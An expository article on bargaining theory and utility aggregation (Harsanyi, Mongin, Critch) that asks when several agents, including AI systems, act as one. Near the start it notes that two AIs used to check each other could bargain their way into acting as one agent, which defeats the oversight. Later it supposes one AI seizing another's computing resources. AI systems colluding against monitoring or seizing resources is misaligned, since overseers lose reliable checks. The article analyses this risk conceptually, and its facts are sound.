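# When Bargaining Agents with Different Values Become One Agent

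## What agents, utility functions and bargains are

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who want different things but can all gain by reaching an agreement. Parties who bargain well enough begin to behave as a group much like a single party would. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have each had reason to ask when a group of agents amounts to one agent. An agent here is any system whose choices we can explain by its aims and beliefs. People are agents, and companies and computer programs may be too.

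Suppose two AI systems share a data centre. One aims to prove theorems and the other to design medicines, and neither values the other's results. At first they waste a good deal of machine time blocking each other. Then they strike a perfect deal, in which every hour of computing goes to whichever job does most for an agreed blend of theorems and medicines, and neither system can back out. If an outsider now offers to rent them more machines or buy some of theirs, they answer as a single system that cared about both theorems and medicines would, which raises the question of whether the outsider is dealing with two agents or one.

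Some AI safety proposals depend on having separate agents, because they use one AI to check another's work and assume that two systems with different aims will not cover for each other. If the two can reach a bargain that makes them act as one agent, that agent is in effect checking its own work.

### Lotteries and utility functions

To judge whether two agents act as one, we first need an account of how one agent acts. The standard account comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It starts from lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have stated probabilities. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash gives the example of a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. That is a lottery, and a certain Buick also counts as one, with a probability of 1. Suppose there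 is also a Ford, which Smith likes least of the three.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) restates them in modern form. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good, so Smith can compare the Buick with a coin toss between the Cadillac and the Ford. Transitivity means that if he prefers the Cadillac to the Buick and the Buick to the Ford, he prefers the Cadillac to the Ford. Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, so some gamble between the Cadillac and the Ford is exactly as good to Smith as having the Buick for certain. Independence, the axiom that rival theories of choice most often drop, means that mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change which the agent prefers.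 If Smith prefers the Cadillac to the Buick, he also prefers a coin toss between the Cadillac and a bicycle to a coin toss between the Buick and a bicycle.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a lottery that yields outcomes A₁, …, Aₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, this expected value is p₁u(A₁) + … + pₙu(Aₙ).

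The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. For each outcome in between, consider a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the probability that makes the gamble exactly as good to the agent as having the outcome for certain. If Smith finds the Buick exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the Cadillac, with the Ford otherwise, the Buick has a utility of 0.7. By independence, that gamble can replace the Buick inside any larger gamble, so a coin toss between the Buick and the Ford is as good to Smith as a 35 per cent chance of the Cadillac, with the Ford otherwise. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

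Hänni also cautions that the result is purely behavioural, which matters for any argument about groups. An agent can satisfy the axioms without having the inner structure of a maximiser or even a concept of utility. Two AIs that keep to a deal could therefore fit one utility function perfectly even though neither contains it.

Not everyone accepts the axioms as conditions on rational choice, and many doubt completeness in particular. Someone torn between a career in music and one in law may be unable to rank them, and may still be unable to after the law firm adds a hundred dollars to its offer. This differs from a tie, which the extra hundred dollars would have broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually has. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in replacing completeness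 with a weaker condition, that the agent could fill in the gaps without violating the other requirements.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, each lottery comes with known probabilities, as in roulette. Outside such games, agents have to supply their own. An expected-utility maximiser in the full sense is therefore an agent whose choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities.

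### Why utilities have no common unit

An agent's choices don't determine the scale or zero point of its utility function. As Nash points out, if u fits the agent's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both describe the same temperatures. This is harmless for one agent, but with two agents it means that their choices don't determine how much of one's utility equals a unit of the other's.

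Nash's own example illustrates the problem. Bill and Jack can barter but have no money, and each values a bundle of goods at the sum of what its items are worth to him.

| Item | Owner at the start | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
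| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

With these numbers, a third party who wants to maximize the sum of the two men's utilities would give Jack the book and Bill the ball, box, pen, toy and knife, and could give the whip, bat and hat to either. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by twenty doesn't change his preferences, so he would make the same choices as before, but the sum would then be largest when he gets everything.

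The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) cites the passage as an example of the orthodox view in economics. List distinguishes comparisons of level (whether Bill is at least as well off as Jack) from comparisons of unit (how large Bill's gain is next to Jack's loss). Only the unit matters for blending two agents' aims, because adding 100 to Bill's utility for every outcome does not change the ranking of blends, while multiplying his utilities by 100 can reverse it.

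List agrees with the orthodox view that observation cannot settle how one person's utility compares with another's, but thinks the view draws the wrong conclusion from this. Similarly, on W. V. Quine's account, everything one can observe of a foreign people's speech is compatible with rival translations, yet people still translate by long-standing convention. A moral judgement, or a fixed rule that ties utility to something observable, can similarly settle comparisons of utility. For the case where utility means the satisfaction of preferences, List reports a rule from Daniel Hausman that assigns 1 to each person's favourite outcome and 0 to their least favourite. Somebody has to choose such a rule, because the facts about people's choices don't supply one.

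A member's weight is the number that multiplies that member's utility in the group's joint utility function. Bargaining is one way to choose the weights. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, observed that bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it", so that differences in utility become comparable during the negotiation. If Shapley is right, the parties can make a deal without first agreeing on weights, because the deal can produce them.

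### Feasible deals and the frontier

The disagreement point is what each member gets if they reach no deal. Bill and Jack would keep their own things, which are worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack. Nash sets both utilities to zero at this point, so that they measure each member's gain from a deal. After that, no constant can be added to either utility function, but each can still be multiplied by a positive number.

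If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. They can both do better. Let Bill hand over the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife, and Bill gains 12 and Jack 5. This deal is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better for one of them without being worse for the other. It has rivals. If Bill holds on to the ball, the gains are 14 and 4; if he gives up the ball after all and Jack holds on to the knife, they are 6 and 7. The set of all the efficient combinations is the Pareto frontier, and along it Bill can gain only at Jack's expense. (The rule for which Nash's paper is famous selects the deal with gains of 12 and 5.)

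Bill and Jack can also make deals that depend on chance. They can settle everything except the knife and toss a coin for that. Before the toss, Bill expects a gain of 9, midway between 12 and 6, and Jack expects 6, midway between 5 and 7. No swap of these goods without a coin toss gives them that pair of gains. By choosing the coin's bias, they can reach any point on the straight line between two deals, because expected utility changes in proportion to the probabilities. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

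A convex set has no dents, so through any point on its frontier one can draw a straight line that keeps the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives a rate of exchange between Bill's utility and Jack's. If Jack's utility counts two and a half times as much as Bill's, the deal that gains Bill 12 and Jack 5 scores 24.5, against 24 for the 14-and-4 deal and 23.5 for the 6-and-7 deal. Each good also goes to the man to whom it is worth more at that rate. Someone who saw only where the goods went could think that one trader with mixed tastes had allocated them, and John Harsanyi's theorem extends the point to whole groups that satisfy the axioms.

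All this assumes, as Nash says, that the bargainers are highly rational and fully know each other's preferences. It also assumes that their agreement is binding, so Jack cannot take the whip and then keep the pen he agreed to give up. An agreement is binding if no member can profitably break it later. As Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), Nash distinguished cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, from non-cooperative games, in which they cannot commit themselves. According to the background paper to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, cooperative theory starts from the possible binding agreements and the players' preferences over them, while non-cooperative theory starts from the strategies open to each player.

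Nash did not want to assume that agreements would be enforced, so he proposed modeling the negotiation itself as a series of moves in a larger non-cooperative game. Any cooperation would then have to follow from what each player could do alone. Half a century later, he returned to the problem in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash, 2008). In this model, players cooperate by accepting the "agency" of another player or of an existing coalition (a subset of members who coordinate their choices by agreement). Each acceptance leaves one fewer party making decisions, which is about as literal a version of many agents becoming one as game theory offers.

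### Four tests of unity

A group can be "one agent" in at least four senses. It is *representable* if one utility function and one set of probabilities fit all its choices. It is *efficient* if no remaining deal would benefit every member. It is *stable* if no member or coalition would gain by leaving or by reopening the deal. It is *integrated* if its decisions come from one process that combines the members' information.

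The two AIs in the data centre are representable and efficient by stipulation, and stable as long as their deal binds. They may or may not be integrated. They might run as a single planner with a shared memory, or each might manage half the machines by an agreed formula and never see the other's files.

Ordinary groups often pass one test and fail another. A married couple may discuss every purchase, share everything they know, and make every arrangement that would please them both, which gives them integration and efficiency. Then one spouse gets a well-paid offer in another city. That raises the spouse's disagreement point and reopens negotiation over how the two divide money and housework, so the couple was never stable in the sense defined above. Over a long enough period, no single utility function will fit their spending either, because the pattern changes with the new terms even though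 neither spouse's tastes have changed.

A firm can be representable but inefficient. Suppose its founder left a rule that every decision must maximize unit sales. The board follows the rule exactly, so one utility function fits everything the firm does. But the owners would prefer larger dividends and the staff a shorter week, and slightly lower sales would allow both. Hänni allows for collectives like this, which have preferences that they do not hold on behalf of their members. If the owners and staff could all renegotiate together, the firm would also be unstable, because everyone would gain by doing so. An arrangement that is stable against every possible coalition, including the whole group, is therefore efficient. The couple's arrangement shows that an efficient one can still be unstable.

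Even agents that share a goal may not act as one. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. The idea goes back to Marschak (1955), who chose teams in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a particularly simple form of organisation to start with. Radner places the theory of teams midway between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games. Two lifeboat crews searching for the same missing swimmer at night, with their radios dead, are a team. Neither crew would gain by defecting, but each steers by only what it can see, so they may both search the same bay when either would have gone elsewhere had it known about the other. Whether the crews are representable as one agent depends on what the observer can see. The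 plan they made in harbour may be exactly the plan a single agent would have chosen for two boats that cannot communicate. But an observer who can see everything both crews see will watch them make moves that no single agent with all that information would make.

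## When one utility function describes a whole group

One utility function can describe a firm that always follows its founder's sales rule, though the function has little to do with what the firm's owners and staff want. But in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that a group must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it respects every preference they all share and obeys the same axioms as a rational individual. Harsanyi wanted a foundation for utilitarian ethics, but the mathematics applies equally to a family, a federation of states or two AIs.

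### The aggregation theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and a group with members 1 to m. Each member's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so member i has a utility function uᵢ. The group also has preferences among the same lotteries, and these satisfy the axioms too, which gives the group a utility function U. Everyone uses the same probabilities. Finally, whenever all the members find two lotteries equally good, so does the group, a condition known as Pareto indifference. Then there are numbers c₀, c₁, …, cₘ such that

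U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + … + cₘuₘ.

The constant c₀ has no effect on choices, and the other numbers are the members' weights.

The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which is easy to overlook because the probabilities are part of a lottery's definition. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that the theorem does not extend well to cases like a horse race, where bettors judge the odds differently.

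Pareto indifference is a weak condition that even allows negative weights. Hänni points out that a group trying to minimise the sum of its members' utilities would satisfy it, since such a group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists what follows from stronger conditions.

| If the group … | then the weights … |
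|---|---|
| is indifferent whenever every member is | can have any sign |
| also finds p at least as good as q whenever every member does | can all be zero or more |
| also prefers p whenever, in addition, at least one member prefers it | can all be positive |

Pareto indifference requires a group to be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post about how an AI could combine everyone's preferences, argues that a group that violates this condition can make choices all its members dislike. Suppose two AIs in a data centre don't care what colour the lights on the server racks are, but the group they form strictly prefers blue to green. Both AIs would also like a faster chip. If the group has to choose between blue lights alone and green lights with a tiny chance of the chip, both AIs prefer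 the green offer. But by continuity, if the chance is small enough, the group still chooses blue, which both members think is worse. A group whose members agree about at least one thing must therefore satisfy Pareto indifference if it is never to make such a choice.

The theorem also assumes that the members and their preferences are fixed. The same post warns that if the sum covered whoever existed at the time, people would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to shift it in their favor.

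### Why it has to be a sum

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion." But you can see where it comes from in a small case. Suppose a night's computing can end in four ways: no result, a theorem only, a medicine only, or both. The theorem AI gets a utility of 1 if there is a theorem and 0 otherwise, and the medicine AI gets 1 if there is a medicine and 0 otherwise. Let the group's utility be 0 for no result, *a* for a theorem only, and *b* for a medicine only.

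Suppose one coin toss yields both a theorem and a medicine on heads and nothing on tails, while another yields the theorem on heads and the medicine on tails. Each AI has a one-half chance of getting what it wants under either toss, so both AIs are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be too. If the group values the theorem alone at a, the medicine alone at b, and neither at 0, the second toss is worth (a + b)/2 to it, so having both results must be worth a + b. The group's utility function is therefore a times the theorem AI's plus b times the medicine AI's. It cannot include a bonus when both succeed or a penalty when only one does.

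Hänni's general proof expresses the same idea in linear algebra. It represents each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome, and each lottery as a vector of probabilities, so expected utility is their dot product. Changing from one lottery to another means adding a vector w whose entries sum to zero, and member i is indifferent to the change if uᵢ · w = 0.

The group's vector U is the sum of two parts: a combination of the members' vectors uᵢ and the constant vector (1, …, 1), and a remainder w that is perpendicular to all of them. Because w is perpendicular to the constant vector, its entries sum to zero, so adding a small multiple of w to the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely gives another lottery. Every member is indifferent between the two lotteries, because w is perpendicular to every uᵢ. By Pareto indifference the group is indifferent too, so U · w = 0.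 But U · w is the squared length of w, so w is zero and U is a weighted sum of the members' vectors plus a constant. The proof that the weights can be non-negative under the stronger condition is similar. If U were not such a combination, there would be some change that every member found at least as good and the group found worse.

A group that combines utilities in any way other than a weighted sum will in some cases reject an option that all its members prefer. Suppose a group of two maximises the expected product of their utilities, perhaps because a product is high only when both do fairly well. The group must choose between an outcome that gives each member 0.4 for certain and a coin flip that gives one member 1 and the other 0. The certain outcome has a product of 0.16, while the flip has a product of 0 whichever way it lands, so the group rejects the flip. But both members prefer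 the flip, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5.

A single utility function can represent this group, since the product assigns a number to each outcome, but the group's choice is inefficient. The group could avoid this mistake by multiplying its members' expected utilities instead, which gives the flip a score of 0.25. But it would then prefer the flip to either of its possible results, which both score 0, and that violates independence. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, a group that is both coherent and responsive to unanimous preferences has to add its members' utilities.

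The LessWrong post presents this as a reason to give up any extra term for equality in an AI's utility function. A commenter objected that people don't have to accept a conclusion they dislike just because it follows mathematically, and should instead ask which premise they reject. Those who care about fairness between members usually reject the axioms as applied to the group.

### From efficient plans to weighted sums

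A second way to derive the weighted sum assumes only that the group picks an efficient plan. The group need not have preferences among all lotteries or satisfy any axioms.

Plot every feasible plan as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. The set of these points is convex, as it was for Bill and Jack. Let x be an efficient point. The points that are better than x for every member also form a convex set, and none of them is feasible. Two convex sets that don't overlap can always have a straight line between them (or, with more than two members, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). This line passes through x, and it has the form

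w₁u₁ + … + wₘuₘ = constant,

with no feasible point on the higher side. So x maximises that weighted sum. None of the weights can be negative, because the points on the higher side include ones that are far better for any given member and barely better for the others, and a negative weight would put those on the lower side. Conversely, any plan that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is efficient, since an improvement for one member at no cost to the others would raise the sum.

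The ratio of the weights is unique if the frontier curves smoothly at x, because only one line touches it there. At a corner, many lines touch the frontier, so a range of weights leads to the same plan.

The weights depend on which plans are feasible, so two AIs that strike one efficient deal on Monday and another on Tuesday might use different weights each day. Their choices would then fit no single weighted sum, and both AIs could do better by trading across the two days. Suppose Monday's last free hour of computing is worth 3 to the theorem AI and 1 to the medicine AI, and goes to the medicine AI. Tuesday's is worth 1 to the theorem AI and 3 to the medicine AI, and goes to the theorem AI. Each decision is efficient on its own, because neither AI could have gained more that day without the other losing. Over both days, each AI gains 1. If they had swapped the two hours, each would have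 gained 3.

An efficient plan for both days uses a single set of weights, so it cannot contain such a pair of decisions. Hänni accordingly notes that one can state a stricter Pareto condition if the probabilities of the choices the group will face are known. Parties who bargain case by case can be efficient each time and still look inconsistent, but the more of the future a bargain covers, the more they will look like one agent with stable aims.

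### When the frontier is flat

A straight stretch of frontier causes problems for merging agents into one maximiser. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, whose utilities are each proportional to how much cake they have. The frontier for dividing one cake is a straight line from all for Alice to all for Bob. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, whichever of them has the larger weight gets the whole cake, however small the difference. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so the smallest incentive could lead it to give the whole cake to one of them.

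Ngo finds all three mergers unsatisfactory. Bob would refuse the first and Alice the second, while the third gives neither of them any security. They could toss a coin to choose between the first two, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to both of its possible results, and whoever lost the toss would have a strong incentive to back out.

One commenter replied that this fails to take linear utility seriously. An agent whose utility is proportional to cake would accept nothing half the time in return for slightly more than double the rest of the time. Suppose two agents share a budget that buys two cakes for whichever of them is easier to supply that day, or one cake for the other, and that each is equally likely to be the easier one. If they split the budget evenly, each gets one cake on days when it is easier to supply and half a cake on other days, an average of 0.75.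 A merged agent with equal weights would spend everything on whoever was easier to supply, so each would average one cake. Before they know who will be easier to supply, both prefer the merger. If they had diminishing returns to cake, as most people do, the weighted sum would divide a cake between them without an extra rule. With utility equal to the square root of one's share, equal weights give each of them half the cake and a utility of about 0.71, against an average of 0.5 from tossing a coin for the whole.

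Ngo accepted these points but thought the deal would fail if the bargaining was even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob would each have reason to lie about how hard it was to supply them. If either learned that no more cake was coming, that person would want to defect. An ally of Alice's might also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice ate them, which could divert Bob's resources to her. These problems of honesty and stability are good reasons to doubt that agents would reach such a merger or keep to it, but if the deal did hold, one utility function would still fit everything the merged agent did.

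Another commenter proposed that the merged AI begin by tossing a coin to decide which agent to become. The coin would be weighted to match the point on the line the two had agreed on, and from then on the AI would maximise only Alice's cake or only Bob's. Before the toss, both expect what they bargained for. The commenter added that this method needs the flat stretch to end in corners. If the frontier curves smoothly away, no set of weights picks out the end of the stretch, and the AIs would need some way of approximating it. The commenter also expected agents with realistic preferences to face a curved frontier, where they could merge without a coin.

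The comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* contain an earlier version of this exchange. One AI gets a utility of 1 if 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, the other gets 1 if 90 per cent becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A merged AI that was certain to make either product would leave the other AI worse off than war, whereas a fair coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which is better for both. So the merged AI has to prefer the toss to either certain outcome, which independence forbids. The commenter who devised the case suggested looking into why von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality doesn't seem to be "closed under bargaining". When told that the AIs could toss a coin and then build an ordinary maximiser, the commenter replied that the maximiser would not embody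 their joint preferences, because the two AIs would have chosen the lottery themselves.

Both commenters are right, but about different moments. An agent that gives equal weight to Alice and Bob can choose the coin toss, but only as one of many tied options. It would accept a cake one per cent larger on condition that Alice gets all of it. Alice and Bob, still bargaining, would not, because Bob would object. After the toss, there is a single maximiser that gives no further weight to the loser's interests. Flat frontiers therefore allow perfectly coherent mergers, but the group cannot be represented as one agent just before the toss, and the loser has strong reason to leave afterwards.

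Ngo also questions whether efficiency is the right requirement. He describes a couple who each make some of the decisions and can't always consult each other first. Their choices will sometimes clash, so they fall short of the frontier. They could reach it by letting one spouse decide everything with both their interests in mind, but the other would have no guarantee that the first would keep considering both. Ngo thinks most agents in this position would rather keep some power and accept the inefficiency.

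### What one utility function leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem establishes that weights exist but not what they are. Sometimes the group's choices don't determine them either. According to Pivato, the weights are unique, up to a common multiple, if for each member there is some pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. Without such pairs, different weights can produce identical behaviour. If two members want exactly the same thing, the group's choices are the same however their combined weight is divided between them. If they want exactly opposite things and have weights of 3 and 2, their joint utility function is the first member's, as it would be with weights of 1 and 0.

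The original theorem also doesn't settle what happens to the weights when a member's aims change. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the weights depend on the utility functions one starts with. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, responded with a version that covers every possible combination of members' utility functions. This version also requires that the group's ranking of two options depend only on the members' utilities for those two. The same weights then apply even when members' aims change.

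A similar result holds for groups that merge in stages. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, assume that when two separate groups both find one option at least as good as another, and one of them strictly prefers it, the combined group strictly prefers it too. If the members' preferences are varied enough and share some minimal agreement, each member has the same weight in every group it joins. If the combined group has to respect only weak preferences, members can instead be ranked, with a group ignoring its lower-ranked members whenever a higher-ranked one is present.

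Sen also had a more basic objection, which John Weymark developed: the sum may reveal less about the group than it appears to. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem". Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are numbers we can use to predict choices among lotteries, and other numbers would work just as well. Suppose we replace each member's expected utility by e raised to that power, and do the same for the group. The new numbers rank every lottery as the old ones did, but the group's number is now a product of powers of the members' numbers, so whether such a group "adds" or "multiplies" is a matter of notation. The group that maximised the expected product was different, because multiplying utilities within each outcome before averaging changed its choices.

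For ethics, this raises the question of whether the sum has anything to do with well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory offered one, so the dispute is largely about words. Whether one utility function can represent the group depends only on choices, so that result holds whichever side is right. But the objection to Harsanyi means that a weight of one half is not evidence that a member is doing half as well as it could.

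A group can also fit one utility function because one member has taken control. Suppose the theorem AI seizes the medicine AI's half of the machines and uses them all for theorems. The pair's choices now fit a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 0, and they meet the first two conditions in the table. They fail the third, because the theorem AI won't help the medicine AI even when helping wouldn't reduce its output of theorems. Giving medicines a weight of one in a million would meet the third condition but leave the medicine AI barely better off. Whether the weights came from a bargain or a seizure, the pair's choices would look like those of one agent to an outsider renting machines to them.

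## Members with different beliefs or different patience

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, but bargainers often don't. Suppose the theorem AI thinks a shipment of new chips has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the data centre by Friday, the medicine AI puts the chance at 10 per cent, and neither changes its mind on hearing the other's figure. They would still like to form a group that has one utility function and one set of probabilities, and that respects every preference they share. In general, they can do this only if the group ignores one of them.

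### Mongin's impossibility result

Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory covers cases like the shipment, where there are no agreed odds. In it, an agent's choices reveal its own probabilities as well as its utilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asked whether a group of such agents could itself satisfy the theory. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial groups, which follow a single member, can do so. Under a strong Pareto condition, which makes the group side with a member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, no group can.

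The theorem AI finds "a theorem if the chips arrive" as good as a 90 per cent chance of a theorem from a random-number generator that both AIs trust. The medicine AI doesn't care about theorems, so it is also indifferent between the two, and the group must be as well. If the group gives theorems any weight, it must therefore put the chance of the chips arriving at 90 per cent. By the same argument about medicines, it must put the chance at 10 per cent. The group can avoid this contradiction only by giving one of the AIs no weight. The contradiction doesn't arise if the members have the same probabilities, which is Harsanyi's case, or the same utilities.

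Mongin came to think that the Pareto condition was at fault because it applies even when people agree on a choice for incompatible reasons (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, 2016). The standard example comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). Two gentlemen are considering a duel, and either can back down. Each gets a utility of 1 from winning, −5 from losing (fatally) and 0 from no duel. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefers to fight. But with equal weights, their utilities sum to −4 whoever wins. They want opposite outcomes, and they agree to fight only because they also hold opposite beliefs about who will win.

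Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only when the members agree on the probabilities of everything that the choice depends on. With this restriction a group can exist, and its utility function and probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. The two AIs, for example, could settle on a 50 per cent chance that the chips will arrive. Such a group can be represented as one agent, but it may be inefficient in its members' own judgment, since it would call off a duel that both gentlemen want.

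Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that this is not a defect. Tastes cannot be wrong, so a trade based on different tastes is a clear gain, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that at least one person is mistaken. They would count a deal as an improvement only if some single set of beliefs could justify it to everyone involved. The duel fails this test because each man would need a better than five-in-six chance of winning, and no single set of beliefs can give both men that chance.

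### A machine that settles its owners' bets

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and UC Berkeley, kept efficiency and gave up common beliefs instead. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), he considers two parties, such as rival nations, that might build one powerful AI system to serve them both instead of racing to build one each. Each party judges the system's possible plans by its own utilities and beliefs. A plan is Pareto-efficient if no other plan is better by one party's judgement and at least as good by the other's.

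*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with a cake. A robot can give the whole cake to Alice or to Bob, or cut it in half. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

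A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot match this. The colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so the robot ranks the three divisions the same way whatever colour it sees. It gives Alice everything if she has more than two-thirds of the weight, gives Bob everything if she has less than one-third, and halves the cake if her weight is in between. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, it is indifferent between two divisions and could choose between them based on the colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect a utility of no more than 20.

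Critch's theorem describes what an efficient machine does instead. The earlier argument that an efficient plan maximises a weighted sum still works when Alice and Bob calculate with different probabilities, as long as the machine can choose between plans at random before it starts. An efficient plan therefore maximises

w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂]

for some non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ is one under Bob's. We can scale the weights to add up to 1.

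The numbers w₁ and w₂ can also serve as probabilities for an imaginary agent that believes a hidden coin toss has put it into one of two worlds. With probability w₁ it is in Alice's world, where events follow her beliefs and the agent has her utility function. With probability w₂ it is in Bob's world, with his beliefs and his utility function. This agent's expected utility is the sum above, so every efficient plan for Alice and Bob is optimal for this agent.

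As the imaginary agent observes things, it revises its view of which world it is in. By Bayes' rule, the odds on Alice's world change according to how well her beliefs predicted the observations, compared with Bob's. After observations o, the machine therefore has to choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂ | o],

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice's and Bob's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the machine had done. In other words, the machine judges each person's utility by that person's own beliefs, and shifts weight towards whoever predicted better. If the two share all their beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, the weights never shift, and Harsanyi's fixed sum returns.

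If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake shifts the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

Small disagreements can have large effects if they last long enough. Suppose Alice thinks each day has a 60 per cent chance of rain and Bob thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Every wet day multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.2, and every dry day by 0.8. If it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, the ratio goes from 1 to about 7.5. After a thousand days at the same rate it is over 500 million, and the machine in effect works for Alice alone. Bob agreed to this because he expected the ratio to move about as far in his favour.

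### Whether the machine is one agent

An outsider who watched the robot divide many cakes could model its choices as those of a single agent that thinks red and green equally likely. This agent would care nine times as much about Alice's share as about Bob's when the cake was red, and the reverse when it was green. The same construction works for any efficient plan, so Critch's machine can be represented as one agent, but only if its utilities may depend on what it observes as well as on who gets how much cake.

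The fitted agent cares about matching people to colours, which neither Alice nor Bob does. The robot's choices also don't reveal how likely it thinks a red cake is. An agent that thought red three times as likely as green, but cared a third as much about what happened to red cakes, would make the same choices.

The robot is efficient by construction but only partly integrated, because its single decision process never pools what Alice and Bob know. Suppose Alice is confident because she saw the baker buy red colouring. A single agent with her evidence would use it in every decision, but the robot uses it only to work out what is good for Alice. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, raises a related objection to this kind of construction: if the machine knows more than its owners, deferring to their separate beliefs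 serves them badly, and it would be better to get them to agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell assume that attempts to reach agreement have already failed, and that Alice and Bob still disagree although each knows what the other believes.

It is also doubtful that the bet makes Alice and Bob better off. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30, compared with 40 for the even split. Each of them expects to gain, but they can't both be right. The bet also fails the 2013 test, because it favours Alice only if the chance of red is above two-thirds and Bob only if it is below one-third. And once the cake is on the table, the loser has good reason to demand half. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

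Critch's machine is best described as one planner with two separate views of the facts. It can carry out a consistent plan, and it would give one answer to an outsider who offered it a deal. But it would not use the same probability that the cake is red for all its decisions.

### Giving the group its own beliefs

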